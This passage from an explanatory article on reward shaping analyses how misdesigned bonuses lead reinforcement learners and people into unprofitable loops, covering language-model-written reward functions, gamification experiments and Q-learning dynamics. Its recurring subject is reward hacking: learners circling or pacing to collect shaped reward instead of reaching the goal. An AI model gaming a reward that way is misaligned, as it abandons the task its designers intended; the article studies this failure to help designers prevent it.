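In pole balancing, only failure ends the task early. Harutyunyan and colleagues added 0.1 points whenever the learner pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This pseudo-reward was not potential-based either, but it did much less damage than the one in the grid, because a learner that keeps collecting it also keeps the pole up, as the task requires. However, a policy that holds the pole perfectly upright is optimal for the task but earns no bonus, because the pole leans to neither side, so the best policy under the shaped reward would let the pole sway.

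The conflict is sharper when the learner is supposed to get somewhere. Take a simulated one-legged hopper that gets 1 point for every step on which it has not fallen, plus a reward v for its forward speed. Standing still is safe and, with γ = 0.99, worth 100 points. Hopping earns 1 + v per step, but suppose that each step carries a 1% risk of a fall that ends the episode. Its value is then

(1 + v)/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = (1 + v)/0.0199,

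which exceeds 100 only if v is above 0.99. The speed reward has to be about as large as the survival bonus before the hopper has a reason to move. Without the survival bonus any positive v would do.

### Penalties that make a bad ending attractive

A penalty on every step can cause the opposite problem, where the learner takes the nearest exit, as in the side door example. The smallest penalty that can cause this depends strongly on the distance to the goal.

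Let the goal be worth 10 points and n steps away, and put a pool of lava one step away, which ends the task and is worth nothing. Each step costs p. Going to the goal is worth

10γⁿ⁻¹ − p(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

and stepping into the lava is worth −p. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 20 steps away, the lava is better if p is above 0.48. With a goal 100 steps away, a penalty of 0.06 is enough. The discounted reward at the goal shrinks with distance while the penalties on the way add up, so a step cost that works in a small training room can fail in a large one.

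A learner that has not yet found the goal is worse off. It has found only penalties for staying in the task, so a penalty of any size makes the lava look better than exploring further. With Φ = −distance, however, the pseudo-rewards have the same discounted total whether the learner ends in the lava or at the goal.

### Reward functions written by language models

The bicycle and soccer examples date from the 1990s, but designers still make the same mistake, and so do language models that write reward functions for them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a task description and had it write a Python function that returns the shaped reward. Most of their tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the learner sees only a 7 × 7 patch of cells. In DoorKey, for example, the learner has to find a key, unlock a door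 and reach a goal, but the task itself gives a reward only for reaching the goal.

The learner trained for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and γ = 0.99. Wang and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds and had the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write a new function for each seed. In one condition they used its first attempt. In another the model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs, with the results and a list of common mistakes in front of it. These are the average success rates in the last 100 episodes for five of the nine grid tasks:

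| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | Model's revised function | Function written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards helped a great deal where the learner almost never found the goal without them. Where it often could, as in LavaGap and FourRooms, every kind of shaping in the table lowered the average, including the functions that people wrote. Loops may not explain every drop. Some of the functions the model wrote confused the numbers that stand for the actions, and a bonus that rewards the wrong thing can fail without creating a loop.

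One of the model's reward functions for the larger DoorKey task gave the learner 0.02 points for every step forward. The learner accumulated a high shaped reward by walking in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this kind of failure "reward flooding".

A bonus of 0.02 for each step forward can make circling worth more than reaching a 1-point goal. The tightest circle on a grid alternates a step forward with a turn, and with γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1.0. A wider circle, around the edge of a block of 3 × 3 cells, has eight steps forward for every four turns and is worth about 1.3. Reaching the goal on the 20th step is worth 0.83, plus at most 0.36 in bonuses on the way, so the wider circle is worth slightly more. The learner can also discover this circle without a key.

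Another function gave 0.2 points for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. Each reward was given only once, so neither could create a loop. But the function also gave 0.01 points for every step on which the learner held the key while the door was shut. Holding the key and never opening the door was therefore worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 point, four times the bonus for opening it. In the trial run, the learner succeeded 29% of the time. The model then replaced the continuing bonus with a reward for progress across the room, and success rose to 67%. After further revisions, it reached 99% in full training. Because the model changed several things at once, the figures don't show how much of the gain came from removing the bonus.

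Wang and colleagues do not consider one-off bonuses safe in general. Such a bonus cannot accumulate, they write, but it can still change which path the learner prefers, as it did when the delivery robot detoured through the hall. They consider bonuses repeated at each step more directly harmful in tasks that end, because these can favour longer paths or a later ending. With a time limit and no discounting, a learner in the two-cell corridor would pace until the last moment and then step to the goal if it could observe the time remaining.

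It is unclear how often models write rewards that create loops, because the review of the generated functions was qualitative and gives no counts. On the larger DoorKey task, failure came mainly from the reward function rather than bad luck in training, and learners with a bad function failed reliably. When Wang and colleagues trained ten learners on the same function, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 when they kept the training seed and changed the function.

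The size of a bonus could matter just as much when no model had written it. Wang and colleagues also tested a novelty bonus on the smaller DoorKey task, which the learner could solve without help. When the bonus had a weight of 0.01, the learner still succeeded every time. It succeeded in 14.8% of episodes at a weight of 0.1 and in 4.5% at 0.5. This pattern would be expected if the learner chose between novelty and the goal, although the success rates alone do not show what it did when it failed.

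A high shaped reward with a low success rate is a warning sign of a loop, so the revision procedure raised an alarm when a trial run's mean shaped reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. The alarm caught some real loops, but it can also go off when a learner is making useful progress and has not yet succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched it off on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100%, though they used only three seeds per condition. In simulated running tasks, which have no success criterion, the alarm went off every time and led the model to delete useful parts of its reward function.

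Warning the model about reward loops before it writes a function may prevent many of them. In a later comparison, the instructions told the model to avoid rewards that accumulate through repetition and to prefer one-time milestones, and they fully documented the programming interface. On the larger DoorKey task, first attempts now led to average success rates of 79.2% with Haiku 4.5, 91.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On KeyCorridor, the rates were 52.1%, 84.2% and 62.7%. Revising the functions afterwards produced no statistically significant gain once Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Because the new instructions combined the warning with better documentation, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The success rates on KeyCorridor are also low enough that many functions may still have misled the learner.

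## An experiment in which people were led into an unprofitable loop

People respond to added rewards too. Shops, schools and health apps use points, levels and badges to steer behaviour, a practice called gamification. Lieder and Griffiths treated such points as pseudo-rewards in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification* (2016) and tested whether shaping theory predicts which of them help human players. One of their four groups got a one-sided bonus for progress, like the one that sent the simulated bicycle in circles. Players in that group often chose flights that were part of a loop that earned nothing.

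### The flight-planning game

Lieder and Griffiths recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each player steered a plane between six cities. Every city offered two flights, and the map showed how many points the player would gain or lose on each. Each of the 24 trials started in a random city and had a 1 in 6 chance of ending after every flight, whatever the player chose, so trials lasted six flights on average. Because each flight was only 5/6 as likely to happen as the one before it, the discount factor was γ = 5/6.

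Only the flight from Smithsville to Jonesville pays well, at 140 points. The difficulty is getting back to Smithsville cheaply. The best route goes through Williamsville and Bakersville, and one round of it earns

140 − 30 − 70 − 30 = 10 points.

This route is hard to find because the flight from Williamsville to Bakersville loses 70 points, while the other flight from Williamsville loses only 30. The larger loss is worth taking only because the player can earn the 140 points again two flights later. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a player has to plan four flights ahead to see this. They adapted the game from a task that Huys and colleagues had used to show that people often miss a good plan if it includes a large loss.

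The number of people recruited is uncertain. Lieder and Griffiths report 250, but a later account of the experiment, with the same test results, gives 200. Of these, 186 remained after the researchers excluded people who had answered very fast or scored very low, leaving 40 to 50 players in each group.

### Four maps of the same six cities

The control group saw the task rewards. The other three groups saw a map on which each number was the sum of the task reward and a pseudo-reward. They did not know that pseudo-rewards had been added.

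For the "optimal" map, the potential of each city was its value under the best policy. These values are 94.7 for Smithsville, 48.9 for Bakersville, 10.8 for Clarksville, −15.3 for Brownsville, −29.2 for Williamsville and −54.4 for Jonesville. The pseudo-reward for a flight is then 5/6 of the value of the destination minus the value of the departure city. At Williamsville the shaped rewards are

- to Bakersville: −70 + (5/6) × 48.9 + 29.2 = 0,
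- to Brownsville: −30 + (5/6) × (−15.3) + 29.2 = −13.5.

By the Bellman equation, the best flight from any city scores 0 and any worse flight scores below 0. The pseudo-reward already accounts for the effects of later flights, so a player who looks only at the next two numbers will choose correctly.

Computing these values requires solving the task completely, which a designer can rarely do. The "approximate" map therefore used a guess based on distance. Smithsville got a potential of 140, the two cities one flight away (Clarksville and Bakersville) got 70, and the three cities two flights away got 0. This guess is far from the true values, but it still gives a potential-based pseudo-reward.

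The pseudo-reward on the fourth map was 50 points for every flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville. Flying away carried no penalty, so this bonus is not potential-based.

To keep the average reward the same on all maps, Lieder and Griffiths subtracted the mean pseudo-reward from each flight. Five of the twelve flights earned the progress bonus, so its mean was 250/12, or 20.8 points. Subtracting a constant is harmless here because chance alone decides how many flights a trial has. The rounded results are:

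| Flight | Task reward | Optimal | Approximate | Progress bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithsville to Jonesville | 140 | 2 | 8 | 119 |
| Smithsville to Brownsville | 30 | −76 | −102 | 9 |
| Jonesville to Williamsville | −30 | 2 | −22 | −51 |
| Jonesville to Clarksville | −70 | −5 | −4 | −41 |
| Williamsville to Bakersville | −70 | 2 | −4 | −41 |
| Williamsville to Brownsville | −30 | −12 | −22 | −51 |
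| Brownsville to Jonesville | 30 | 2 | 38 | 9 |
| Brownsville to Clarksville | −30 | −4 | 36 | −1 |
| Clarksville to Bakersville | −30 | 2 | −34 | −51 |
| Clarksville to Smithsville | −70 | 0 | −16 | −41 |
| Bakersville to Smithsville | −30 | 2 | 24 | −1 |
| Bakersville to Williamsville | 30 | −42 | −32 | 9 |

Two of these numbers differ from those in Lieder and Griffiths's table. Their table lists +41 for the flight from Clarksville to Smithsville under the progress bonus, although the rule gives −41. It also lists a task reward of −70 for the flight from Bakersville to Williamsville, but the numbers on all three altered maps fit only if that reward is +30. Maps of the game published later show −41 and +30, so the table's two numbers are probably misprints.

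### How the bonus favours a loop that earns nothing

A shorter way back to Smithsville goes from Jonesville through Clarksville. One round of this loop earns −70 − 70 + 140 = 0 in task rewards, so a player gains nothing by flying it repeatedly.

Both loops contain two flights that bring the plane closer to Smithsville, so each earns 100 points in bonuses per round. The short loop collects them in three flights and the best loop in four. Before the subtraction of the mean, the averages per flight are

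- short loop: (0 + 100)/3 = 33.3,
- best loop: (10 + 100)/4 = 27.5.

The bonus has reversed the ranking of the two loops, and the difference is larger when we account for the fact that the trial may end at any time. For a player in Jonesville, the expected total on the altered map is 18.7 points for the short loop and −31.8 for the best one. A perfect planner with this map would therefore fly the short loop, even though it is unprofitable.

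A player who doesn't plan at all would also fly the loop. In Jonesville, the flight to Clarksville shows −41 and the alternative shows −51. In Clarksville, the flight to Smithsville shows −41 and the alternative again shows −51. In the task's own rewards, these flights look worse than the alternatives, at −70 against −30, and Lieder and Griffiths call them "reckless".

A much smaller bonus could have misled players who planned ahead. The short loop becomes better than the best loop once the bonus exceeds about 14 points. But the flight from Jonesville to Clarksville looks better at first sight only if the bonus exceeds 40 points, because the bonus has to make up the difference between −70 and −30. A bonus of 20 or 30 points would therefore have been most likely to mislead the players who thought furthest ahead.

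A penalty for leaving Smithsville would not necessarily have removed the short loop's advantage. If the designer deducts the same 50 points for any flight that increases the distance, the short loop averages 16.7 points per flight and the best loop averages 15. The short loop stays ahead because the flight from Smithsville to Jonesville undoes two steps of progress but is penalized as if it undid one.

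Subtracting 50 points for each step lost (100 for that flight) cancels the pseudo-rewards around every loop. The short loop is then no longer profitable, but flying from Jonesville to Clarksville remains slightly better than flying to Williamsville because, as in the corridor, the penalty comes later and is discounted. The best plan on such a map goes from Clarksville to Bakersville and on to Smithsville. Like the best loop, it earns 10 points per round in the task, but it incurs the 70-point loss one flight sooner, which matters when a trial can end at any time.

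### What the players did

Lieder and Griffiths scored all participants by the task rewards, whichever map they had seen. The table shows the median score per trial and the median time per choice. For comparison, the last two columns give the expected scores of two imaginary players who believe the numbers on their map, one who always takes the flight with the higher number and one who plans perfectly.

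| Map | Median score | Seconds per choice | Looks one flight ahead | Plans perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards (control) | −18.75 | 1.72 | −29.4 | 9.2 |
| Optimal | 5.00 | 1.14 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Approximate | −5.00 | 1.65 | −6.1 | 9.2 |
| Progress bonus | −21.25 | 1.12 | −45.3 | −6.5 |

Players given the optimal pseudo-rewards scored highest, and even those given the crude distance-based potential scored higher than the control group (p = 0.004). Players given the progress bonus scored about as badly as the control group. Yet they decided as quickly as players given the optimal pseudo-rewards, so deciding quickly and confidently didn't mean they were choosing well.

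The bonus mostly changed which mistakes people made. They took the two reckless flights, from Jonesville to Clarksville and from Clarksville to Smithsville, much more often with the bonus map than with the other maps. The control group's typical mistake was avoiding the 70-point loss at Williamsville, which the optimal map largely eliminated.

The pseudo-rewards on the approximate map come from a potential, but they also make both reckless flights look better than their alternatives (−4 against −22 in Jonesville, and −16 against −34 in Clarksville). Players with this map chose worse than the control group in those two cities and in Brownsville, but better in the other three. Their median score was close to what a player who looks one flight ahead would get. So a pseudo-reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still push short-sighted people towards a worse one.

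The reckless flight looked attractive on both maps, but only the progress bonus kept rewarding it in the long run. On the approximate map, one round of the short loop loses 12 points, while a round of the best loop earns 6, so players who keep track of their totals can find out that the flight is a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths compared the first five trials with the last five. Players with the approximate map had become more likely to choose correctly in Jonesville, while players with the progress bonus had become less likely to do so (p = 0.01).

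The p-value overstates the evidence for this effect of practice, because the tests counted individual choices, and the 144 or so choices each player makes are not independent. Practice could also have made a difference in any of 24 combinations of city and map. Even in the control group, which had no misleading rewards, choices in one city got worse.

### Misled but not poorer

The progress bonus did not detectably lower people's scores. The difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.47), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +13 points per trial, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial loss or a substantial gain.

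The expected scores in the table help explain this. A player who flew the unprofitable loop perfectly would get −6.5 points per trial, which is 15.7 points less than the best policy earns but more than the typical control player managed. Short-sighted players with the original map tend to circle between Jonesville, Williamsville and Brownsville, which loses 30 points per round, so a loop worth 0 is an improvement for them.

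The fourth map could also lead short-sighted players into a different loop. In Bakersville, it shows 9 points for returning to Williamsville and −1 for going on to Smithsville. A player who always takes the higher number will shuttle between Bakersville and Williamsville, losing 40 points of task reward on each round trip. Even on the altered map, the round trip adds up to −32, so a player who planned better would have avoided it. Some of the group's losses probably came from such short-sighted choices rather than from the loop that the bonus made optimal.

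The groups' scores might have diverged with more practice. Control players who learned to plan could reach 9.2 points per trial, whereas players who learned to follow the progress bonus perfectly would stop at −6.5. Twenty-four trials were too few for most people to get near either limit.

It is also debatable whether these players made a mistake. Lieder and Griffiths told them to score as many points as possible, and the only points they could see included the bonus, so the short loop was the best choice by that measure. Each player could also earn up to $2 extra, in proportion to how their score ranked within their group. The researchers don't specify whether this ranking used the points on the screen or the task rewards. If it used the points on the screen, flying the loop earned players money.

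Like a reinforcement learning program, these players received only the shaped reward. The experiment shows that people adapt to a badly designed reward, but not that a bonus can draw people away from a goal they can see and care about.

### Showing the points separately

In a second experiment, Lieder and Griffiths let some players see the pay and the guidance side by side. The task rewards were now in dollars, at a tenth of the old numbers, and the guidance came as stars without monetary value. Stars helped to promote the player's pilot from trainee to senior captain. All pseudo-rewards came from the optimal value function, and the groups differed only in how they saw them:

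| What players saw | Median dollars per trial |
|---|---|
| Dollars only | −0.73 |
| Pseudo-rewards already added to the dollars | 0.42 |
| Dollars, and pseudo-rewards as stars | −0.50 |
| Dollars, and the sum of both as stars | 0.17 |

Stars helped when they showed the sum of a flight's dollars and its pseudo-reward, since players could then follow the larger number of stars. When stars showed only the pseudo-reward, players had to add dollars and stars for each flight, and they did not perform significantly better than without any stars (p = 0.83). Players had been told that the sum mattered, but many apparently didn't do the arithmetic or didn't trust it.

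If people ignore a helpful pseudo-reward that they can tell apart from their pay, they may also ignore a harmful one. Lieder and Griffiths did not test this. Displaying the progress bonus as separate stars would have shown whether people still fly the short loop when they can see that it earns nothing.

### To-do lists, new skills and glasses of water

Later studies applied the same method to tasks outside the flight game. In one, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments and got a $20 bonus only if they finished all five. Some saw points next to each assignment that reflected how much closer it would bring them to the bonus. Of this group, 85% finished, compared with 56% of those who saw no points or the same number of points for every assignment. The points helped mainly by getting people to start, since nearly everyone who completed one assignment completed them all.

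A follow-up study included a badly designed pseudo-reward. The to-do list had ten assignments, five from a project worth $20 and five from a project that took as much work but was worth $1. One group got points in proportion to the length of each assignment, which rewarded both projects equally. In this group 42% worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of those without points and 11% of those whose points reflected the project's value.

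With about 43 people in each group, the gap between 42% and 33% could easily be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that well-designed points keep people away from worthless work than that badly designed points attract them to it. Nobody could complete an assignment twice, so length-based points could draw people into worthless work, but not into a loop.

Xu, Wirzberger and Lieder (2019), in *How should we incentivize learning?*, studied the choice between using an old skill and learning a new one. Their 450 participants moved a spaceship across a board to a destination worth 20 points. They could get there in ten steps with the arrow keys or look for the one letter key, out of 26, that teleported the ship there. They lost a point for each step and each failed attempt to find the key. The game had a 6% chance of ending after each round. A participant who always tried new keys until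 one worked would earn 154 points on average, compared with 8 for one who always used the arrow keys.

Without guidance, 42% of people never tried a single letter key. One group received "brain points", which equalled the points lost or gained on the move plus the change in the value of the player's skills. With brain points, a failed attempt no longer looked like a pure loss, because it left fewer keys to try. The share who found the right key rose from 15% to 24% (p = 0.052), and the average score doubled from 24 to 48 points (p = 0.04). The test for the scores was one-sided, so the improvement is less certain than it looks.

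*Gamification of Behavior Change*, by Lieder, Chen and colleagues, models how habits form, because a goal like drinking more water has no final step at which a designer could place a reward. In the model, a habit has a strength s between 0 and 1. Doing the intended behaviour raises s to s + 0.1 × (1 − s), and skipping it lowers s to 0.9 × s. They assume that the behaviour takes effort 1 − s, which shrinks as the habit grows, and that the benefit arrives when s passes 0.9.

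The points for drinking are proportional to the gain in value, which equals 1 − s. They offset the assumed effort, just as the optimal pseudo-rewards in the flight game brought every best flight to 0. Someone who had drunk the intended glass on two of the previous seven days started with s = 2/7. Drinking on the first day then earned 9 points, and failing to drink lost 4. As the habit grew stronger, drinking earned fewer points and failing to drink generally lost more.

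A chatbot awarded these points for 21 days in a 40-day field experiment with 132 recruits. People who got points reported drinking as intended on 14.7 days on average, compared with 11.6 days for people who got only reminders and verbal feedback, or neither. In the weeks after the points stopped, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment shows that points helped, but Lieder and colleagues did not test whether their formula worked better than a simpler one, such as a fixed number of points per glass.

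### Whether such incentives can be gamed

The developers of this method have claimed that incentives built with it cannot be gamed. Xu and colleagues say more carefully that the theorem guarantees their brain points do not encourage worse learning strategies. Both claims hold when the player finds the best policy and the designer has modelled the task correctly. Real players and tasks may differ from this in several ways.

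People may not look far enough ahead. The approximate map met the theorem's conditions but still led people to make worse choices in three of the six cities. Only a potential equal to the optimal value function also protects players who look only one step ahead. Lieder and Griffiths point out that computing it requires perfect knowledge of the task and of what the person wants.

The program may also be wrong about what the person has done. The to-do-list website crossed off an essay once it was long enough, so padding would have earned the same points as a thoughtful answer. The water chatbot asked users whether they had drunk the glass, so the quickest way to get points was to press "yes" without drinking. There is no evidence that participants cheated like this, but the theorem can't prevent it, because the program awards points for the state it has recorded, which may not be the real one.

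Adding a constant to every pseudo-reward can also cause trouble. In the star version of the flight game, the designers did this so that the totals would predict long-run earnings. In an app whose users decide how long to continue, such a constant would act as a survival bonus, rewarding them just for continuing.

Hand-made point systems have no such guarantee even in theory, and people do exploit them. Xu and colleagues cite an educational game by O'Rourke and colleagues that awarded brain points for effort and persistence. The points made students play longer and persist more, but students could easily collect them without learning anything new. Students also exploit many of the computer tutors used in schools, and some keep practising skills they have already mastered to put off the harder work of learning the next one. Xu and colleagues compared their own brain points only with a game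 that had none, so we don't know how much harder their points are to exploit than points a designer has chosen by hand.

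## Why learners fall into such loops and stay there

A learner can repeat an unprofitable loop for two reasons. In an optimal loop, the loop earns more shaped reward than anything else the learner could do, so a better learner enters it sooner and stays. In a learning trap, another policy would earn more shaped reward, but the learner hasn't found it because it has explored too little or looks too few steps ahead. Practice can free a learner from a trap but makes an optimal loop more likely. Both effects seem to have occurred in the flight game, where practice improved the choice in Jonesville on the approximate map and worsened it on the progress-bonus map.

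### How Q-learning finds the loop

The two-cell corridor, with its 10-point goal and 1 point per forward step, can produce either an optimal loop or a trap. Suppose a Q-learner has reached the goal, and its estimate for finishing from the near cell is 11 points. For simplicity, let the learning rate be 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

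With γ = 0.99, a step forward from the far cell changes its estimate to

1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89,

and the next step back from the near cell gives

0 + 0.99 × 11.89 = 11.77.

Stepping back now beats finishing, so the learner does it again, and every round trip raises both estimates:

| Round trips | Forward from the far cell | Back from the near cell | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.89 | 11.77 | 11 |
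| 2 | 12.65 | 12.53 | 11 |
| 10 | 18.24 | 18.06 | 11 |
| 100 | 45.01 | 44.56 | 11 |
| Limit | 50.25 | 49.75 | 11 |

With γ = 0.9, the same two updates give 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9 and 0.9 × 10.9 = 9.81. The value of stepping back stays below 11, so the learner keeps finishing however long it trains.

At γ = 0.99, the first step back looks good only because the learner expects to finish soon afterwards. Of the 11.77 points, 10.78 come from finishing and 0.99 from the extra bonus. But the learner keeps putting off finishing. If it finishes after 100 round trips, only about 1.5 of the 44.56 points come from finishing, and the rest come from bonuses for pacing.

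A lower learning rate delays the switch. Suppose the rate is 0.1, every episode starts in the far cell, and the learner tries stepping back on one in 20 visits to the near cell. Once the estimate for the far cell has settled at 11.89, it takes 26 updates, or about 520 visits to the near cell, for the estimate for stepping back to climb from 0 past 11. Until then the learner almost always walks straight to the goal, and a designer who stopped training then would think the bonus had worked. Harutyunyan and colleagues' learner in the 20 × 20 grid also got worse with training, as we would expect if the loop was optimal.

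At γ = 0.9, the same corridor can trap a learner that has not yet found the goal. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the learning rate is again 1, and the learner always chooses the action with the higher estimate. Its first step forward raises the estimate for that action to 1. In the near cell, both actions still have an estimate of 0. If the learner happens to step back, the estimate for stepping back becomes 0.9. This is higher than the 0 for finishing, so the learner never tries the goal. It paces back and forth forever and earns 4.7 points, although finishing would earn 11.

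A single accidental step to the goal is enough to get this learner out of its loop, whereas the learner with γ = 0.99 will keep pacing however often it reaches the goal. A designer who doesn't know which problem a learner has can place it at the goal a few times and see whether its behaviour changes. The designer can also run a policy that solves the task and compare its discounted shaped reward with the looping learner's. If the loop earns more, extra exploration will only make the problem worse.

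### Why the effect of a bad potential wears off

A potential-based pseudo-reward can trap a learner in a loop, but it cannot make the loop optimal when finishing is best under the task reward. Wiewiora's proof that such shaping is equivalent to choosing starting estimates explains why. He compares a shaped learner, which receives the pseudo-rewards and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a), with an unshaped learner, which receives only the task reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

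Suppose both have the same experience: they take action a in state s, receive task reward r and arrive in s′. The error by which Q-learning corrects the shaped learner's estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

If the unshaped learner's estimates are higher by the potential of each state, its error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The term Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so taking it out of the maximum shows that the two errors are equal. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount, and the gap between them is still Φ(s). The same argument applies to the next experience.

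Within a state, this gap is the same for all actions, so the two learners choose alike if their choices depend only on how the actions' estimates differ. This is true of always taking the best-looking action, of taking it except for an occasional random move (ε-greedy), and of the common softmax rule, which picks better-looking actions more often.

In the corridor with Φ = −distance, the unshaped learner starts with estimates of −2 in the far cell and −1 in the near cell. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, its first step forward raises the far cell's estimate by 0.101, from −2 to −1.899. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives a pseudo-reward of 1.01 for the same step, which also raises its estimate by 0.101.

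Starting estimates are guesses, and experience gradually replaces them. Suppose a designer gets the potential backwards, with 2 in the far cell and 1 in the near cell. Stepping back then earns a pseudo-reward of 0.98, and stepping forward earns −1.01. In the equivalent version without pseudo-rewards, the learner starts with an estimate of 2 for the far cell and 1 for each action in the near cell. If it starts in the near cell and first tries stepping back, with a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.99, its estimate for that action becomes 1.98. But pacing earns nothing in the task, so each round trip lowers the estimate by about 2%. On the 35th step back, the estimate falls below 1, so the learner tries the goal next, earns 10 points, and never paces again.

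This learner escapes without any random moves. But with the 1-point bonus for stepping forward, each round trip earns a new point, which enters the update just as the first one did. No choice of starting estimates could reproduce that effect, because each trip adds new evidence in favour of the loop.

Unlearning a bad potential can still take far too long. Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the learner must find a goal, the search time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the learner's initial estimates are below the true values. If the estimates start high and actions have predictable results, the search time grows only polynomially. High estimates fall for the actions the learner tries, so it moves on to the ones it hasn't tried.

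### When a good potential does not help

The starting estimates can also spoil the effect of a good potential. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a Q-learner on a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. They gave it the best possible potential, the optimal value of every state. With starting estimates of 0, the learner soon reached the goal by a short route, and it did better still with a tiny adjustment of 0.01. With starting estimates of 1 or −1, it had not converged on a good route after 100,000 steps.

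A first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. Here, as on the optimal map of the flight game, the best action always earns a shaped reward of 0 and any other earns less. If the estimates start at 1, the first update lowers the estimate of every action, even the best one, so the learner has to try them all, often many times. If the estimates start at −1, the first update raises the estimate of even a slightly wrong action, and the learner repeats that action instead of looking for a better one.

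To fix this, Müller and Kudenko shift the whole potential by a constant. This changes the shaped reward of every ordinary step by the same amount, but the potential still favours the same states. On another grid, where the reward was 0 for ordinary steps and 1 at the goal, only the shift that matched the starting estimates led to the optimal route within 250,000 steps.

The shift created a trap when each step had a task reward of −1. For starting estimates of 0 and γ = 0.95, the matching shift is −20 points. An episode ended at the goal or after 250 steps, and the potential had to be 0 wherever it ended, so the final step gained 20 points from the shift even if the learner had run out of time. In some of the five runs, the learner got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out, while in others it quickly learned to reach the goal. The shift had not changed the optimal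 policy. Müller and Kudenko expect that enough random exploration would eventually free the stuck learners, though not within the training time they allowed.

They found no such division between runs when a neural network stored the estimates. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, only a shift parameter of 0 or 1 led to reliable success, and the ten runs behaved alike. In a pole-balancing task, every positive shift parameter they tried kept performance close to zero. Those learners may have failed because a positive parameter adds points to the final step, and dropping the pole is the quickest way to reach it.

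### How many steps ahead the feedback lies

How soon a learner finds the best policy under the shaped reward depends partly on how long it waits for useful feedback. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this delay by the reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the optimal policy visits, the learner can identify the best next action, with a small chance of error, by looking H steps ahead. The better choice must also stand out from the random variation in rewards, or the learner would need too many trials to recognize it.

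One analysis covers a simple learner that tries every plan within the horizon. With two actions and predictable results, there are 32 plans of five steps and 32,768 plans of fifteen, so the training needed grows exponentially with the horizon. The learner only has to learn how to act in the states that a good policy is likely to visit, so the total number of states does not matter. A bonus that shortens the horizon can therefore greatly reduce training, even in a very large task.

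Laud and DeJong then tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, which had about 30 actions per episode to cover as much ground as possible. They used a pseudo-reward that had already worked well and varied only the delay before the learner received it. The walker first averaged 11 metres after this many episodes:

| Pseudo-reward received | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
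| As an average after every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| As an average after every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

These figures come from learning curves averaged over ten runs. Delay slowed learning, but far less than exponentially. Increasing the delay from 1 action to 15 roughly tripled the training time, while the number of possible plans would have grown by a factor of thousands.

A learner can find the best policy under the shaped reward more easily if it needs to look only a few steps ahead, whether or not that policy solves the task. In the two-cell corridor with γ = 0.99, a learner in the near cell has to look only three steps ahead to prefer the loop, because going back, forward and then to the goal is worth 11.77, compared with 11 for finishing at once. By this measure, the loop is easy to learn. A learner finishes at once if it looks only one or two steps ahead or discounts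 heavily, although limited foresight traps learners in other tasks.

### Trainers who give mostly positive feedback

Learners can also get their rewards from a person who watches them and presses a button. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone had a learner use such rewards to plan ahead in tasks that ended at a goal. Human trainers tended to give more reward than punishment, and they found that this bias creates a problem for learners with a high discount factor. A learner can return to where it was with a net gain in reward, which they call the problem of "positive circuits."

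This acts like a survival bonus. If a trainer's feedback averages about 0.2 points per step around some circuit and reaching the goal earns 1 point, a learner one step from the goal should finish only when γ is below 0.8. Generous praise along the way can therefore keep a far-sighted learner from ever finishing, even if a short-sighted learner responds to it as the trainer hoped.

Making the learner short-sighted is therefore a possible fix, but it gives up much of what the learner could do. A learner that considers only the next reward needs feedback on every decision, whereas one that looks further ahead can work out which steps lead to a goal it has already found. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, citing Knox and Stone's *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), note that short-sightedness prevents loops of several steps but also prevents useful generalization to future actions.

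Whether the learner keeps looping also depends on what happens when it reaches the goal. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) distinguishes tasks split into separate episodes from tasks that continue indefinitely. Suppose that reaching the goal in the two-cell corridor doesn't end the task but puts the learner back in the far cell. It can then earn 12 points every two steps by going to the goal repeatedly, compared with 1 point every two steps for pacing. The bonus for stepping forward is the same as before, but the learner no longer gives up future bonuses by reaching the goal.

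### Feedback as reward and feedback as a message

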